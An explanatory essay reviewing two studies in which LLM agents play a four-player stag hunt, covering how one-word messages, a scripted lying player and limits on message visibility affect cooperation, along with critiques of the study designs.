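In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 play a four-player stag hunt. Each model got 10 points if all four hunted stag. A model that hunted hare always got 3, and one that hunted stag got nothing if any other hunted hare. Hunting stag therefore has the higher expected score only if each of the others is more than about 67% likely to hunt stag, since 10 × 0.67³ is about 3.

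Without messages, the models never hunted stag. When each could first send one word to the group, they hunted stag 96.7% of the time. In other groups, which had two pairs of models from the same families, messages raised the rate from 52.2% to 100%. The word they sent was usually "stag".

The effect is large, but this is an easy case for cheap talk, because a hare hunter gains nothing by misleading the others. The models that could send messages were asked which word would "convince others to coordinate", a hint that the other models didn't get. The instructions also used the name "stag hunt", and the models had probably come across the game in their training.

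In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) used the same payoffs over five rounds, with 20 groups in each condition. When the original four models could all exchange messages, everyone hunted stag in 77% of rounds. El Mir and colleagues then replaced one player with a program that always sent "stag" but hunted hare, so the group could no longer succeed. The other players hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% in the last.

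After the first betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek usually stopped hunting stag for good, while Qwen and Llama mostly went back to it at least once. Mixtral and DeepSeek averaged 2.42 points a round, and Qwen and Llama averaged 0.45. Hunting hare throughout would have earned 3 points a round. Groups that included GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.6 also split into models that stopped hunting stag and models that kept trying it.

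In another condition, the program always sent "stag" but hunted it only half the time. For a model to benefit from hunting stag, each of the other two models had to be about 77% likely to hunt it too. By the last round, the models hunted stag only 48% of the time. All four players hunted stag in 12% of rounds.

In groups with no planted liar, El Mir and colleagues also limited whose messages each player could see. They told only some of these groups about the limits.

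| Words each player could see | All hunted stag, players told | All hunted stag, players not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' | 5% | 100% |
| Only a central player's (who saw all) | 0% | 80% |

They conclude that cooperation collapsed because the models worried about what they couldn't see, rather than because they lacked the information. The comparison can't establish this, since the instructions differed in other ways. The informed players' instructions included a direction to consider what unseen players might have said and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" Even when every player could see every word, the informed groups cooperated less.

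The uninformed players also weren't told how many others were in the game. A model that received words from two neighbours might reasonably have treated them as the only other players, which would lower the threshold from 67% to 55%. With only one other player, it would be 30%. Some of these groups may therefore have cooperated so well because the models treated the game as easier than it was.

Five of the six models in these studies date from 2024, so newer ones may play differently. To find out whether language models can also create a signal, researchers would have to replace the words with arbitrary symbols, like the tokens that Miller and Moser gave their programs, and remove the name "stag hunt" from the instructions.
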